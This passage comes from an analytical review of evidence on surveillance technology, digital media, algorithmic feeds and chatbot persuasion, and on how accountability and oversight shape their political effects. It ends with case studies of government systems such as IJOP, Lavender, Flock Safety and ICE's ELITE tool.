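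Fewer protests could mean that people are afraid or that the police have become better at managing crowds. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, looked at repression more directly. The study follows about 3,000 Chinese counties through the Golden Shield Project, a national policing system that the government introduced in phases. The first phase gave local police population databases, terminals that tracked identity cards in hotels and stations, and tools for monitoring the internet. About 40 prefectures finished it by 2005 and some 280 finished later. After 2005, counties in the early prefectures spent an estimated 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have, according to a difference-in-differences comparison. A second model, which allows for the possibility that counties already spending heavily adopted the system sooner, gives 3.6 per cent. Xu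 treats the two estimates as upper and lower bounds.

Xu identified the early prefectures from awards that the Ministry of Public Security gave in 2006 for excellent work on the project. This is one weakness of the study, because police bureaus keen enough to win an award may have been about to raise their budgets anyway. The spending data also stop in 2007, and police spending covers ordinary crime as well as repression.

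Xu's figures on political prisoners avoid some of these problems. They come from an American congressional commission's database of people whom China has detained for political reasons. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. The cameras were associated with about 0.1 extra political prisoners per county each year, against an average of 0.13 across all counties. This is a very large relative increase, but it amounts to about one more prisoner per county per decade, or roughly 60 a year across all the pilot counties. The true numbers are probably higher, because the database relies on lists from human rights organisations and must miss many detentions.

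By 2017 the pilot counties and the others had converged. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of known dissidents to arrest, or that people had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation. Chen and Zhan similarly argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance* that surveillance in China makes people more obedient in everyday life at first, but that this effect weakens as they get used to it.

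Counties that had finished the first phase early also increased their welfare spending by less than other counties. In Xu's theory, a dictator who can't tell committed opponents from mild critics has to placate everybody with public services. If he can identify the opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. On this theory, better information for the state might leave people worse off even if they never protest. Local budget limits could explain part of the pattern, but Xu points out that the shortfall in welfare and other public spending was about 60 per cent larger than the rise in security spending.

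Neither study of China can estimate d, because no prefecture or county there has an independent court that could order the cameras off. The studies show what surveillance technology can do where O is close to zero. Xu contrasts dictatorships, where surveillance kept growing, with the United States, where Congress restricted the collection of phone records in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked details of the programme. The main argument predicts such a contrast, but Xu bases it on a few countries and gives no estimate.

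### Exports of surveillance AI

Beraja, Kao and colleagues followed *AI-tocracy* with *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), which uses international trade to compare countries with different institutions. It covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 in which companies from 36 countries sold surveillance AI to buyers in 136 others. The deals come from press releases, news reports and an earlier survey by the Carnegie Endowment, so secret sales are missing. China had 250 deals and the United States 215. The paper uses Polity, a long-running index of regime types, to separate mature democracies from a combined group of autocracies and weak democracies.

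In the combined group, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest made a purchase from China about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely in the same year. Mature democracies showed no such response. The combined group did not buy more of China's other advanced technology when unrest rose, which makes it less likely that unrest just coincided with a trade boom.

The next comparison comes closest to the direct test. For each country, the team measured how election quality had changed since 2005–2007, before the trade began, using a dataset that records, for example, whether the government harassed the opposition or biased the media. They then tested whether quality fell further in countries that had bought more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest.

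| Importing countries | Number | Change in election quality per standard deviation of imports | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies and weak democracies | 46 | −0.556 | 0.209 |
| Mature democracies | 45 | +0.091 | 0.026 |

A drop of 0.556 is large, since the typical spread of the index among autocracies and weak democracies is only about 0.6. The estimate stays between −0.53 and −0.70 when the team accounts for total AI imports, unrest, trade and national income. The small positive estimate for mature democracies becomes indistinguishable from zero after such adjustments. This looks like the pattern a negative d would produce, in which the same technology accompanies decline only where institutions were already weak.

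Beraja and colleagues nevertheless interpret both the decline and the imports as results of a government's move toward tighter control. If they are right, the figures would look the same even if the cameras were never used. Imports of Chinese arms, which followed unrest in a similar way, are consistent with that interpretation. Purchases of American surveillance AI were associated with a decline of about the same size, but the estimate is so uncertain that the association could be due to chance.

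The split by regime type is also too coarse to show which forum matters. Mature democracies have stronger courts than other countries, but most are also richer, and their parties and newspapers differ in many ways. Sorting the 91 countries further by the strength of their courts, legislatures and press would leave only a handful in each group. The results would also depend heavily on the choice of index. The correlation between Polity scores and the election index is 0.348 across countries, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and only 0.178 for changes within each country. Backsliding is a change within a country, so two reasonable measures of it could give different results.

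The team also compares regimes that imported much surveillance AI during unrest with those that imported little. Of the 21 heavy importers, 1 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 light importers. This difference is weak evidence that surveillance entrenches autocrats, because if the six transitions had fallen at random among the 44 countries, the heavy importers would have had one or none of them about 11 per cent of the time.

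### Mobile internet and trust in government

Digital technology also brings information to citizens, and researchers have estimated how censorship changes the effect. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2020) studied the spread of 3G, the first mobile network that let people comfortably browse the web and watch videos on their phones. It combined coverage maps with Gallup interviews of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, and compared regions of the same country that got 3G at different times. The average expansion over the decade, which reached 39 per cent of a region's people, cut confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points from a base of 51 per cent. It also raised the share who thought their government was corrupt by 1.4 points from 77 per cent.

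Confidence in government fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell further where the government controlled newspapers and television. People also seem to have learned about real corruption, since actual scandals, including those in the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, raised perceptions of corruption more in regions with 3G than in those without it. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of the government.

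The main threat to this result is that phone companies may have built networks first in places where opinion was already shifting. Guriev and colleagues found no fall in confidence before 3G arrived. The result also held when they used lightning, which damages equipment and slows network construction, as a source of delay unrelated to politics. Confidence in the local police did not change, as one would expect if people judge the police from direct experience.

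Voters acted on what they learned, at least in Europe. Across 102 parliamentary elections in 33 democracies, the average expansion of 3G over the decade reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Governing parties lost support even when they were populist. These losses look like voters holding governments accountable, but information about corruption does not explain why only populists benefited. The researchers also had no data to test how far false stories contributed.

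*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles on digital media and politics. Apparent benefits, such as more political participation, appeared often in autocracies and emerging democracies, while apparent harms, such as polarisation, populism and declining trust, were more pronounced in established democracies. This suggests that strong institutions do not protect a country from every political effect of technology, though the review concerns the use of digital media and not surveillance. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up*, three other researchers repeated the review in 2025 with studies up to March 2024 and confirmed the findings.

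The replication makes it less likely that the reviewers misread the literature, but it doesn't show that the correlations are causal. Oswald, who co-wrote the original review, says researchers still urgently need to find out "What causes what?" The outcomes are also mostly attitudes and behaviour, which may change a lot before a political system does. Declining trust is especially hard to interpret. The review treats it as a likely harm, but citizens who learn that their ministers take bribes ought to trust them less. To distinguish harmful losses of trust from justified ones, researchers have to check whether trust falls more under corrupt governments than under honest ones, as Guriev and colleagues did for 3G.

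## Experiments on being watched and being persuaded

Experiments can separate cause from coincidence more cleanly than comparisons of countries, because researchers decide at random who reads a warning about surveillance or gets a different news feed. The argument that weak accountability leads to technoauthoritarian rule includes two claims that experiments can test. One is that surveillance silences people, and the other is that whoever runs a platform or a chatbot can shift its users' political views. These experiments do not vary oversight, so even a clear result cannot show whether a stronger court or regulator would have prevented the harm.

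### Reading and speaking under surveillance

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used the publicity as a natural experiment. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear it will get them into trouble. Penney tracked 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, chosen using a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles drew over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

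Views dropped by more than 30 per cent immediately after the revelations. The article on Hamas distorted this figure, because its readership rose sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the drop was just under 25 per cent, and traffic went from growing by about 41,000 views a month to shrinking by about 26,000 a month. English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15 per cent of its traffic in the same month, so a chilling effect could account for the remaining 10 percentage points or so.

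Penney also compared the 30 most privacy-sensitive terrorism articles with articles about domestic security agencies, which should worry readers less. In one version of the analysis, the terrorism articles lost 26 per cent of their views and the security articles lost 19 per cent, though the second drop was not statistically significant. After a correction for the similarity between consecutive months' traffic, the drops were 25 and 7 per cent. The gap between the two groups is therefore 7 or 18 percentage points, depending on the method. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, which would make the later fall look steeper.

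A separate study by Marthews and Tucker, which Penney cites, found that Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent. Together the two studies make some chilling effect likely, but its size is uncertain. Some people may have searched elsewhere instead of stopping, since traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, rose after the revelations.

Later researchers randomly assigned people to receive reminders of surveillance. In an early American experiment, described in Slate (2016), a notice about surveillance made people less willing to express political views if they thought most Americans disagreed with them. The notice had the same effect on people who considered the surveillance necessary for national security.

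Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks. Every three days, each participant read a news article on a sensitive subject, with a 70 per cent chance of getting a version that drew attention to data collection instead of a control version. For example, one control article covered new abortion bans in American states, while its counterpart covered women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans. Participants then rated how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the subject online. The surveillance version lowered a person's comfort by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. It also cut the odds that they felt comfortable searching for more information by 13 per cent, and the odds that they would disclose something personal by 23 per cent.

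People felt only slightly more closely watched after surveillance articles than after control articles, averaging 3.77 and 3.69 on a five-point scale. Comfort with sharing opinions fell by more than that, so other differences between the paired articles may explain part of the effect. The study also found little sign that the effect accumulated. People who happened to receive more surveillance articles were less comfortable searching, but the differences in their comfort with sharing opinions or personal details were not statistically significant. Most people received a similar number, though, so the study could easily have missed a modest cumulative effect.

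Switzerland has strong data protection law and no secret police. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a similar test in Kazakhstan, where security forces killed hundreds of people during the protests of January 2022. In November 2023, 5,025 people answered an online survey. Before the political questions, one group read that the government might be able to see their online activity, another read that encryption protected their answers, and a control group read only standard instructions. The reminder of surveillance raised the share who chose "prefer not to answer" by 3.3 percentage points on average, from a base of about 30 per cent. It had no effect on a harmless question about working hours.

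Most of the effect came from a question about whether protest for political change is justified. It also came mainly from people who followed foreign media, whose refusals rose by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 among everyone else. This group was generally more willing to answer, so the reminder silenced some of the people best placed to tell others what the state media leave out.

Silence of this kind can make a government look more popular than it is. In the control group, 25.1 per cent called Russia's invasion of Ukraine justified and 43.3 per cent called it unjustified. Among those given the reminder, the figures were 26.0 and 39.2 per cent. A pollster who counted only those who gave an opinion would have seen support rise from 37 to 40 per cent, although hardly anyone had become more favourable. The change in refusals on this question was only marginally significant, so the example illustrates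 how silence can distort a poll but doesn't reliably measure the size of the effect.

The promise of encryption had no detectable effect. Karpa suggests that people react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it. A simpler explanation is that participants didn't believe the promise. The survey company paid them through their phone numbers, and Kazakhstan requires every SIM card to be registered to an identity document. The experiment did not test whether a legal safeguard, such as requiring a court to approve each search, would have made people more willing to speak.

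Surveillance doesn't always silence people. Festic and colleagues list several studies with weak or null results, including a survey by Mak and others of 504 people in Hong Kong before and after the national security law took effect. The survey found no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but responded by managing their privacy more carefully and becoming more politically active. On the whole, reminders of surveillance make some people more cautious by a few percentage points. Experiments cannot ethically expose people to years of arrests, which may silence them far more than reading a reminder in a survey.

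### Russian accounts and Facebook feeds

After the 2016 American election, many people feared that Russia had swayed voters through fake accounts. Content from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran such accounts, may have reached 126 million Americans on Facebook. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues point out in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that this content made up 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one post in 25,000.

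Budak and colleagues review research by Eady and others, which found that 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to the Russian accounts, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. Exposure was heaviest among Republicans. People who saw more of the tweets did not change their attitudes or voting behaviour any differently from people who saw fewer. The study did not randomly assign exposure, but an effect large enough to swing many voters should still have been visible. Leaks and company disclosures show more fully what such influence operations were trying to do.

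For the 2020 election, independent academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to run randomised trials. They gave some users less content from like-minded sources or fewer posts that friends had reshared. Others got a chronological feed or left the platform for six weeks. These changes altered what people saw, sometimes considerably, but affected their attitudes much less. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that neither the cut in like-minded sources (Nyhan and others) nor the cut in reshares (Guess and others) reduced polarisation.

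These results count against the idea that Facebook's algorithm keeps Americans polarised from day to day and that switching it off would reduce polarisation. They are weaker evidence about how people became polarised, because many participants had already used Facebook for years by 2020.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In a later experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Because X lets people choose between the two, the team could test both switching the algorithm on for users who didn't have it and switching it off for users who did. The sample was 4,965 users, according to *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, a Scimex summary for journalists.

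Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions to the right. Users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had little effect. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, demoted posts from traditional news outlets, and led users to follow conservative activists. Users kept following these activists after the algorithm was switched off, which helps explain why their opinions did not shift back. The team detected no effect on which party users identified with.

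The change in views about the Trump investigations is the result most relevant to technoauthoritarian rule, because a criminal investigation is one way to hold a former president accountable. If a platform's ranking lowers support for such an investigation, the platform weakens a check on someone other than itself. But the experiment did not show that X's owner, Elon Musk, intended this effect. An algorithm designed only to maximise replies might promote the same posts.

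The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off could also come from differences between users, rather than from a lasting effect of the algorithm. People who had chosen the chronological feed for themselves may, for example, be more attentive to politics, or more easily moved by it, than people who had kept the algorithm.

Researchers have also used a browser extension to reorder participants' X feeds without asking X. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) summarises their finding that pushing anti-democratic and hostile partisan posts up the feed increased people's dislike of the opposing party, and pushing them down reduced it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a larger field experiment that tested five alternative ways of ranking posts, each on a separate group of participants.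 One replaced posts about public affairs with others that appealed to both sides. The new rankings reduced polarisation without reducing engagement, so at least some of the harm comes from design choices that a company could change without losing much business.

### Chatbots that argue

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can answer a voter's particular objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and others, 2025) tested how persuasive chatbots are, using 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue added up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the message to the individual had a much smaller effect. The most persuasive methods worked by filling messages with factual claims, but they also made those claims less accurate.

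In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and others had people talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. The conversations shifted candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do.

Newer models have surpassed those used in both experiments, so the results show what AI could do in 2025 and probably understate what it can do now. But they probably overstate its effect in ordinary life, because the participants had agreed to have a political conversation, and few voters seek out a campaign's chatbot. If few people have had such conversations, strong persuasion in a trial is compatible with Scharfbillig and colleagues' finding that generative AI has had little demonstrable effect on recent elections.

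The result on training is the most troubling for accountability, because a developer could make a widely used assistant favour one party through training that no user can see. Each conversation would be private, so rivals could not rebut what the assistant said, much as they could not rebut the German advertisements that only selected voters saw.

### What a trial of individual users misses

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, which they revised in 2026, argue that trials like those on Facebook cannot show what a platform does to a society. Part of their case is that users affect one another. Suppose that a person's attitude Y depends on their own feed and on their friends' feeds:

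Y = a + bT + cF

Here T is 1 if the algorithm ranks the person's own feed and 0 otherwise, and F is the share of their friends whose feeds it ranks. A trial that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered users leaves F close to 1 for everyone, so it measures only b. Someone in the trial with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and passed on. Switching the algorithm off for a whole country would change attitudes by b + c.

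A platform's message can have a much larger effect through users' friends than it has directly. In one American experiment, Facebook let users announce that they had voted and showed them how many others had done so. This produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends, so a researcher who counted only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total. An unaccountable platform that showed such a message only to one party's supporters might decide a close election without changing anyone's mind about whom to support.

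Short experiments can also miss effects that build up over years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues observe that if researchers took the language app Duolingo away from long-time users for a week, the users would still speak the language, and nobody would conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Six weeks without Facebook may likewise not undo the effects of years of use. Short-term effects can even be the opposite of long-term ones. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, and the benefits to their health come much later.

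Trials of ordinary users also don't capture what a platform does to politicians, journalists and the influencers who produce much of its content. If angry posts win more attention, a candidate may write angrier ones, and users in both groups in the experiment will then see them. Russian intelligence also stole emails from Democratic officials in 2016, and American newspapers covered them at length. A voter who read about the emails in a newspaper would count as unexposed in a study of Russian tweets.

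Researchers could answer some of these objections by assigning whole communities to different feeds. Platforms have long tested products this way, but the academics who worked with Meta assigned individuals. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, recruited 520 Americans to discuss politics for four weeks in six private Reddit communities. People who found the discussions toxic or disrespectful were the most likely to post nothing, so other users, like the state, can silence people.

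Experiments on communities are limited by how few communities there are. Six communities can be split evenly between two feeds in only 20 ways, so even if all three with the new feed turned out more polarised than all three without it, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. A convincing trial would need dozens of large communities over months or years, and usually the platform's help.

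That help is itself an accountability problem, because the company under scrutiny has a large say in which questions outsiders can answer. Meta chose to give academics access to its feeds, but Facebook had shut out other researchers who studied it without permission. The experiment on switching X's algorithm depended on a setting that X could remove. Browser extensions need no permission, but researchers who use them can only rearrange posts that the platform's hidden algorithm has already selected.

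### Whether critics overstate the harm

Budak and colleagues think the evidence does not support three common beliefs: that most people see a lot of false or extreme content, that algorithms are mainly responsible for it, and that social media is a primary cause of polarisation and similar problems. Untrustworthy sites made up 5.9 per cent of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. Fake news sites made up 0.1 per cent of Americans' media consumption, including television. Yet Americans estimate that 65 per cent of the news they see on social media is misinformation. On YouTube, 6.3 per cent of users accounted for about 80 per cent of the exposure to extremist channels, and most extreme content reached people who had looked for it.

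Researchers disagree less about how much misinformation people see than the tone of the debate suggests. The estimate in *Fractured Reality*, by Scharfbillig and colleagues, overlaps with the figures that Budak and colleagues collect. The disagreement is over what such numbers imply. Scharfbillig and colleagues describe misinformation as both a cause and a symptom, since insecurity, inequality and distrust lead people to seek out false content, which then strengthens the attitudes that led them to it. They also argue that ranking by engagement favours hostile content even if nobody intends it, because people pay more attention to negative or emotional content.

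A low average can also hide the people who matter most to democratic backsliding. A few per cent of the population is enough to take over a party's local branches or threaten election officials. Budak and colleagues largely accept this point. They think the risk of real-world harm is greatest among the heaviest consumers of false and extreme content, and they recommend holding platforms accountable for helping that content reach them. They also call for platforms to share more data.

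Bak-Coleman and colleagues mainly object to inferring small effects on society from small effects in trials. They expect flaws in such trials to push most estimates toward zero, but accept that some effects, such as those of measures against misinformation, may look larger than they are. The objection is sound, and the Facebook voting experiment supports it, but it shows only that the null results are less reassuring than they seemed, not that a large harm exists. A critic who dismissed every null result as biased would have a theory that no trial could refute. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend combining trials with observational studies that have different weaknesses. This helps in studying the spread of 3G, for example, because mobile internet brought populists votes across Europe over a decade, an effect that no six-week trial could have found.

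Several people in this dispute are assessing their own work. Nyhan co-wrote one of the Facebook experiments, and Lewandowsky co-led *Fractured Reality*. Both sides agree that most of the evidence comes from the United States. Budak and colleagues warn that the harms may be greater outside the United States and Western Europe, in countries with fewer news publishers and more censorship, where platforms invest less in limiting extreme content and often cannot detect it in the local language.

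## Case studies of government surveillance systems

Case studies of existing government surveillance systems can trace where oversight failed and what officials did next. Researchers can run experiments in which people read an article about surveillance, but they can't set up a secret police database in a city to study its effects. Because researchers choose the cases, case studies can't establish how common these failures and responses are.

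Sania and colleagues made one of the widest comparisons, covering six AI systems in six countries. They followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, the public justification, procurement, development, integration with other systems, testing, launch, oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. Their sources included procurement notices, technical audits, leaked screenshots and tribunal testimony. At each stage they looked for features that enable any of six characteristics of authoritarian rule, which they drew from earlier political science:

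- Coercive capacity: how far the executive monopolises force and other means of compulsion.
- Accountability erosion: the removal or weakening of oversight.
- Symbolic safeguards: oversight on paper only, which makes a system look legitimate.
- Information control: the monopoly or manipulation of channels of information, including invasive monitoring.
- Anticipatory repression: coercion or intimidation of people before they have done anything.
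- Boundary control: categories that shut particular groups, usually minorities, out of politics or deny them rights.

| System | Where and for what | Characteristics that its features enable |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States, reading licence plates | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, finding police suspects | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion |
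| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, detecting welfare fraud | Boundary control |
| Lavender | Gaza, identifying targets for the Israeli military | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards, boundary control |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | Xinjiang in China, policing | Coercive capacity, information control, anticipatory repression, boundary control |
| Sfera | Moscow metro, face recognition | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, information control, anticipatory repression |

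### Systems under central control

The police in Xinjiang built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to combine the state's information on the region's Uighurs, including biometric, medical, location and communications data and records of second-hand cars. Some of the cameras that feed it run software designed to pick out Uighur faces. Officials can also report residents for donating to a mosque or preaching without permission. Investigators found that simple rules, not machine learning, determine whom the police detain, although the cameras use advanced computer vision. More accurate algorithms would probably have protected few people, because the rules treat ordinary religious life as suspicious.

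Sania and colleagues describe Sfera, which Moscow introduced as a modernisation, as a system that lets metro passengers pay with their faces. By 2022 the police had used it to identify 141 Moscow residents whom they detained for taking part in protests. Many people who had joined earlier protests also said that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, before any protest had begun. A 2022 Russian law restricts how organisations handle, keep and transfer biometric data, but it exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement, so it does not protect passengers from police use of their data.

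An Israeli military intelligence unit developed Lavender, a system that recommends people in Gaza as targets. Someone who changes phones or addresses every few months is more likely to appear on its list, though many people do both in a war. The Israeli military says that analysts check each target against international law and its own directives. Investigative reports say that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to check that the target was male, and that about 10 per cent of identifications were wrong. Checking a target's sex would not catch a misidentified man. The military has reportedly stopped using Lavender, partly under international pressure, but nobody has confirmed this.

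Sania and colleagues call a system centralised when the executive controls it and it draws on many sources of data. IJOP and Sfera fit this description best. Few people inside such a system can veto anything, and the government that runs it can also exempt it from inspection.

### Systems that nobody quite controls

Flock Safety, a private company with cameras in more than 6,000 American cities, runs a network that escapes oversight. Its customers, who include police forces, businesses, homeowners' associations and individuals, own the data their cameras collect. The private customers receive no legal or ethical training. Some of them share data informally with the police, and local police share it with federal agencies, which lets those agencies get round state laws that restrict the use of licence-plate data. One report that Sania and colleagues cite describes a Texas officer who searched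 cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion.

Police must record a reason when they search Flock's camera network, but investigators found that officers often enter vague ones. If the reason is only "investigation", an auditor cannot tell a search for a stolen car from a search for an officer's former wife. Flock has no means of detecting such abuse. After an improper search, the company can blame the police, and the police can blame the camera's owner, who may never have known about the search. If a city cancels its contract, the rest of the network stays in place.

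Thirteen British police forces use vans that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of suspects. Britain has no specific law on face recognition, only a patchwork of recommendations. Auditors from the University of Essex found that operators had wide freedom to decide when it was proportionate to use the technology, and that procedures changed from one deployment to the next. An early trial at the 2017 Champions League final wrongly matched about 2,000 people with possible criminals, according to a BBC report. The police have since expanded their use of the vans.

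### The system that a city abandoned

SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems that officials have formally dismantled. Amsterdam's welfare department built it to identify potentially fraudulent benefit applications. The department used a model whose reasoning people can inspect, ran a pilot, and let outside evaluators test it. The tests showed that SlimmeCheck was more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship or with non-Western nationalities. After a series of bias audits, the city shut it down, citing data that showed it performed worse than the procedure it was meant to replace.

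Every part of accountability worked in this case. The city had figures, outsiders could question them, officials had a benchmark for the results, and one body could end the project. Sania and colleagues recommend setting performance limits before a pilot begins, partly because clear criteria let politicians cancel a system without losing face.

Testing alone was not always enough to stop a system's use, however. The British police also published results and let outsiders evaluate their vans, but kept the vans in use. One possible reason is that the Essex auditors criticised the operators' discretion and procedures, which a police force can promise to improve, whereas Amsterdam's officials had learned that their new system performed worse at its intended task.

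### Regime type and the choice of cases

Sania and colleagues expected the enabling features to vary significantly between democracies and autocracies, but found that they did not align with regime type. They concluded that authoritarian practices also depend on how developers, administrators and users design and run a system. This limited conclusion is convincing, since American and British police run systems with weak oversight.

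But two of the six characteristics, accountability erosion and symbolic safeguards, are themselves accountability gaps, which makes the coding partly circular, like the democracy indices. Without those two, regime type looks more important. Only the Chinese and Russian systems have features that enable information control and anticipatory repression, which are the closest to political control. The division isn't absolute, because the study also cites a report by EFF, an American digital-rights group, that police used Flock's network to watch protesters.

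The coding also records whether a feature is present, not how much harm it does. For example, boundary control covers both SlimmeCheck's biased errors, which the city discovered and stopped, and Chinese software made to single out an ethnic group. Lavender raises a different difficulty because the people it identifies live in Gaza and cannot vote out the Israeli government, even though the study's sources class Israel as a democracy.

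The choice of cases also limits the study. Sania and colleagues selected systems that fitted a list of tools for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and that had enough public documentation in English. This leaves out secret systems, which may be worse. The amount of documentation also doesn't always reflect how open a system is. Because of investigators' work, more is known about the technical workings of IJOP than about those of Flock.

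The study also doesn't examine which features prevent abuse, leaving that for later research. Without comparing abused systems with ones that police use properly, nobody can say whether vague search logs lead to abuse or are common in both. The study is best read as a list of ways oversight fails, and it doesn't estimate how much a given failure raises the risk of authoritarian rule.

Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) covers many more countries. Its chapter on face recognition discusses protests and takes examples from Brazil, Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories, and Britain. Another chapter covers police and border officials who extract data from the phones of activists, journalists and migrants. A third covers spyware, which has also led to lawsuits, with examples from Poland, Greece, Serbia, Egypt, El Salvador, Mexico and the Gulf states.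 Privacy International is a charity that campaigns against such practices, and it collected examples of abuse. The report is useful evidence that the practices occur under many kinds of government, but it cannot show what share of face-recognition or phone-extraction systems governments abuse.

The spyware chapter also includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Journalists and courts have uncovered an unusual amount about another tool that ICE uses.

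### A Palantir app for finding people to deport

In January 2026 the news site 404 Media revealed that ICE was using a Palantir tool called Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, or ELITE. The site's article *‘ELITE’* reports that the tool fills a map with potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person, and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. It takes addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services, among other sources. 404 Media relied on internal ICE material, procurement records and an ICE official's sworn testimony. Later that month it published a version of the tool's manual in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that officers also use ELITE to find "target rich" areas, where they believe many people with some immigration connection live.

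The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to which ICE belongs, describes a much more modest tool in *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in its public inventory of AI systems. DHS says officers were losing time searching criminal records and warrants for addresses in inconsistent formats. Commercial language models now extract the addresses, and officers review the resulting leads before they act. According to the entry, the tool's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on anyone. DHS says the tool went into operation on 7 June 2025, which was seven months before the first press report.

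Both accounts could be true if the tool uses AI to read the addresses and ordinary software to draw the map. But the same entry describes the outputs as "enriched leads" that officers share to coordinate operations, and an officer who wants to arrest someone at home needs little more than a reliable address. The entry is at best an incomplete description of what ELITE does for ICE.

The description determines which rules apply. The Trump administration requires extra risk management only for "high-impact" AI. DHS first presumed that ELITE was high-impact, then decided that it was not. FedScoop, a technology news site, counted 46 active DHS systems that the department likewise presumed were high-impact and then decided were not, many of them at ICE and the border agency, compared with 51 that it accepted as high-impact. A department that classifies its own tools can exempt them from the stricter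 rules, and Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone can challenge the decision.

DHS had previously used human review to justify exempting other tools. Just Security, a law and policy site, objected that people tend to defer to automated outputs, and that a reviewed output can still contribute to a prosecution. The reported 20-second checks of Lavender's targets are an extreme example of the problem.

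The government never published a privacy impact assessment for ELITE, ICE's Palantir app, although the law required one, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026). In such an assessment, an agency explains what personal data a system uses and how it protects them, which might have informed Congress and the public about the app. Five ICE officials told Loftus that ELITE comes as standard on every deportation officer's phone. One officer said that new recruits could open it before they had passed a full background check, at a time when ICE was adding more than 12,000 employees. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, said the app had skipped the usual process for preventing abuse. Neither DHS nor Palantir responded to Loftus.

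American law also requires agencies to sign a formal agreement for some programmes that match personal records between them. The agencies must notify people and let them verify the information before acting against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that there is no public record of such an agreement for ELITE, but they say there is too little evidence to tell whether the law covers the tool. In April 2026 the campaign group American Oversight sued five federal agencies that had produced no records in response to its requests about Palantir's systems.

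### Medicaid records in court

Some of the best evidence about ICE's data comes from a lawsuit over Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. The Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency* recounts that officials had explicitly told enrollees that nobody would use their information for immigration enforcement. In 2025 HHS reversed this policy, and its agency that runs Medicaid signed a data-sharing agreement with ICE. A group of states, eventually 22, sued.

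Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the PI* (2025) that the Medicaid agency appeared to have given ICE "unfettered access" to information about every patient in the country, including citizens. In August he stopped the sharing of the suing states' data until the departments could justify their change of policy.

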